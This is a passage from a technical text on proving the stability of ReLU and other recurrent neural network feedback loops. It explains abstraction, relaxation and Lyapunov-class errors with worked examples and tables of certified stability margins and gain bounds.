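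They demonstrate this on a system with two state variables and four neurons. With the activation function they construct, the state $(0.7321, 1.5697)$ never moves, but a state that starts at $(-0.5, -0.5)$ returns to zero, so a few simulations could easily have missed the problem.

Once we have such a function, we know that no method can prove stability for the whole class, even with other Lyapunov functions or better multipliers. But the loop with the real activation function may still be stable. If it is, we need a narrower description to prove it.

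The two neurons from the Lipschitz example show how this can happen. Consider the loop

$$\dot x = -\tfrac32 x + \phi(x) - \phi(-x).$$

If $\phi(z) = \tfrac34 z$, the right side is zero and the state never moves. This corresponds to a rank-one dual solution with $h = 1$ and $w = (\tfrac34, -\tfrac34)$. With ReLU, the loop is $\dot x = -\tfrac12 x$, which is stable. Abstraction error therefore causes the failure. Adding the ReLU products used earlier to prove $e = 0$ fixes it, with $V(x) = x^2$.

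In discrete time, a dual solution of rank one is no longer enough to disprove stability. Gyotoku, Yuno and colleagues (2025) find in *Detecting Destabilizing Nonlinearities in Absolute Stability Analysis of Discrete-Time Feedback Systems* that such a solution gives either $Ah + Bw = h$ or $Ah + Bw = -h$, and they add a sign condition to exclude the second case. For odd activation functions such as tanh, the second case also disproves stability, because the state then alternates between $h$ and $-h$ forever. Both papers prove their results only for slopes between 0 and 1, and a dual solution of higher rank does not settle whether the system is stable.

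### Measured stability margins

*Stability and Performance Analysis of Discrete-Time ReLU Recurrent Neural Networks* (Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compares slope constraints with ReLU constraints on a loop with one neuron. The linear part of the loop responds to a single pulse with the sequence $2, 1.92, 0.96, 0.48, \dots$, which halves at each step from the second term on. The loop subtracts $\alpha$ times this response from the neuron's input.

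They require $V$ to decrease over a window of $N$ steps rather than at every step. A longer window gives $V$ more time to fall and lets the constraints link the neuron's values at different times. The table shows the largest $\alpha$ they could certify and a limit explained below.

| Window $N$ | Slope constraints | ReLU constraints | $(2^N+1)/7.68$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6516 | 0.6516 | 0.651 |
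| 5 | 0.8636 | 4.2999 | 4.297 |
| 8 | 0.8820 | 33.472 | 33.46 |
| 12 | 0.8911 | 181.543 | 533.5 |

The slope constraints also allow $\phi(z) = z$, for which the loop becomes unstable at $\alpha = 1.087$, so no certificate based on these constraints can prove stability beyond that value. An older test, also based on O'Shea–Zames–Falb multipliers, proves stability up to 1.087 for every function in the class. The gap between 0.8911 and 1.087 therefore comes from the method of proof, including the quadratic function and the division into windows, not from the choice of function class.

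The ReLU loop is stable for every $\alpha \ge 0$. A ReLU output is never negative, so the feedback can only lower the neuron's input. The output therefore never exceeds its value without feedback, and that value decays to zero. As a check, Vahedi Noori and colleagues simulated the loop at $\alpha = 100$ from 20 random starting states, and every run returned to zero. Since the true margin is infinite, describing ReLU only by its slopes causes an infinite abstraction error here.

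The margins with ReLU constraints are still finite, and a single trajectory explains most of them. Choose a starting state $x$ that would halve at each step without feedback, with a positive neuron input. For $\alpha > \tfrac14$, the neuron is on at the first step and off for the rest of the window. After $N \ge 2$ steps, the state is

$$-c\,x, \qquad c = \frac{7.68\,\alpha - 1}{2^N}.$$

A quadratic function has $V(-cx) = c^2\,V(x)$, so it can decrease only if $c < 1$, which means $\alpha < (2^N+1)/7.68$. For windows of 2, 5 and 8 steps, the certified margins match this limit to within the search tolerance, so no relaxation error is detectable. For 12 steps, the limit is 533.5, but the search covered only values up to 200 and stopped at 181.5. The shortfall from 200 must come from relaxation or numerical error.

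Whether the limit counts as abstraction error or Lyapunov-class error depends on how the constraints describe the ReLU. The constraints in this test have no linear terms, so they also allow the flipped ReLU, $\min(0,z)$, and let the neuron switch between the two from one window to the next. The state can then go from $x$ to $-cx$ to $c^2x$ and never return to zero if $c \ge 1$, so the shortfall is an abstraction error. Adding the constraint $w \ge 0$ rules out the flipped ReLU and makes the description exact. The limit stays the same, however, because a quadratic Lyapunov function has the same value at $x$ and $-x$, so the shortfall is now a Lyapunov-class error. To get past the limit without lengthening the window, we would have to change both the constraints and the Lyapunov function.

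Relaxation error can be large in feedback loops too. In a loop with four ReLU neurons, Vahedi Noori and colleagues certified stability up to $\alpha \approx 0.699$ with a standard set of ReLU constraints and up to about 1.1016 with the complete set. Both sets describe ReLU up to sign, and both programs use a quadratic Lyapunov function, so the whole improvement comes from reducing relaxation error. With so few neurons, using the complete set took little extra time, 22.1 seconds instead of 17.5 for 20 values of $\alpha$.

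The same methods can bound a loop's gain, which is the largest ratio of the size of its output signal to the size of a disturbance. The quadratic function is then called a storage function. For a loop with two ReLU neurons, Vahedi Noori and colleagues obtained these bounds:

| Window $N$ | Slope constraints | ReLU constraints |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.379 | 7.556 |
| 2 | 13.450 | 5.530 |
| 4 | 5.844 | 3.466 |
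| 6 | 4.263 | 3.128 |

The bound of 4.263 holds for every activation function with slopes between 0 and 1. At least $34.379 - 4.263 = 30.1$ of the one-step slope bound therefore comes from the method of proof, not the choice of function class. At six steps, the slope bound is at least $4.263 - 3.128 = 1.135$ above the true gain of the ReLU loop. We cannot tell how much of that difference is abstraction error without finding the largest gain any function in the slope class can produce.
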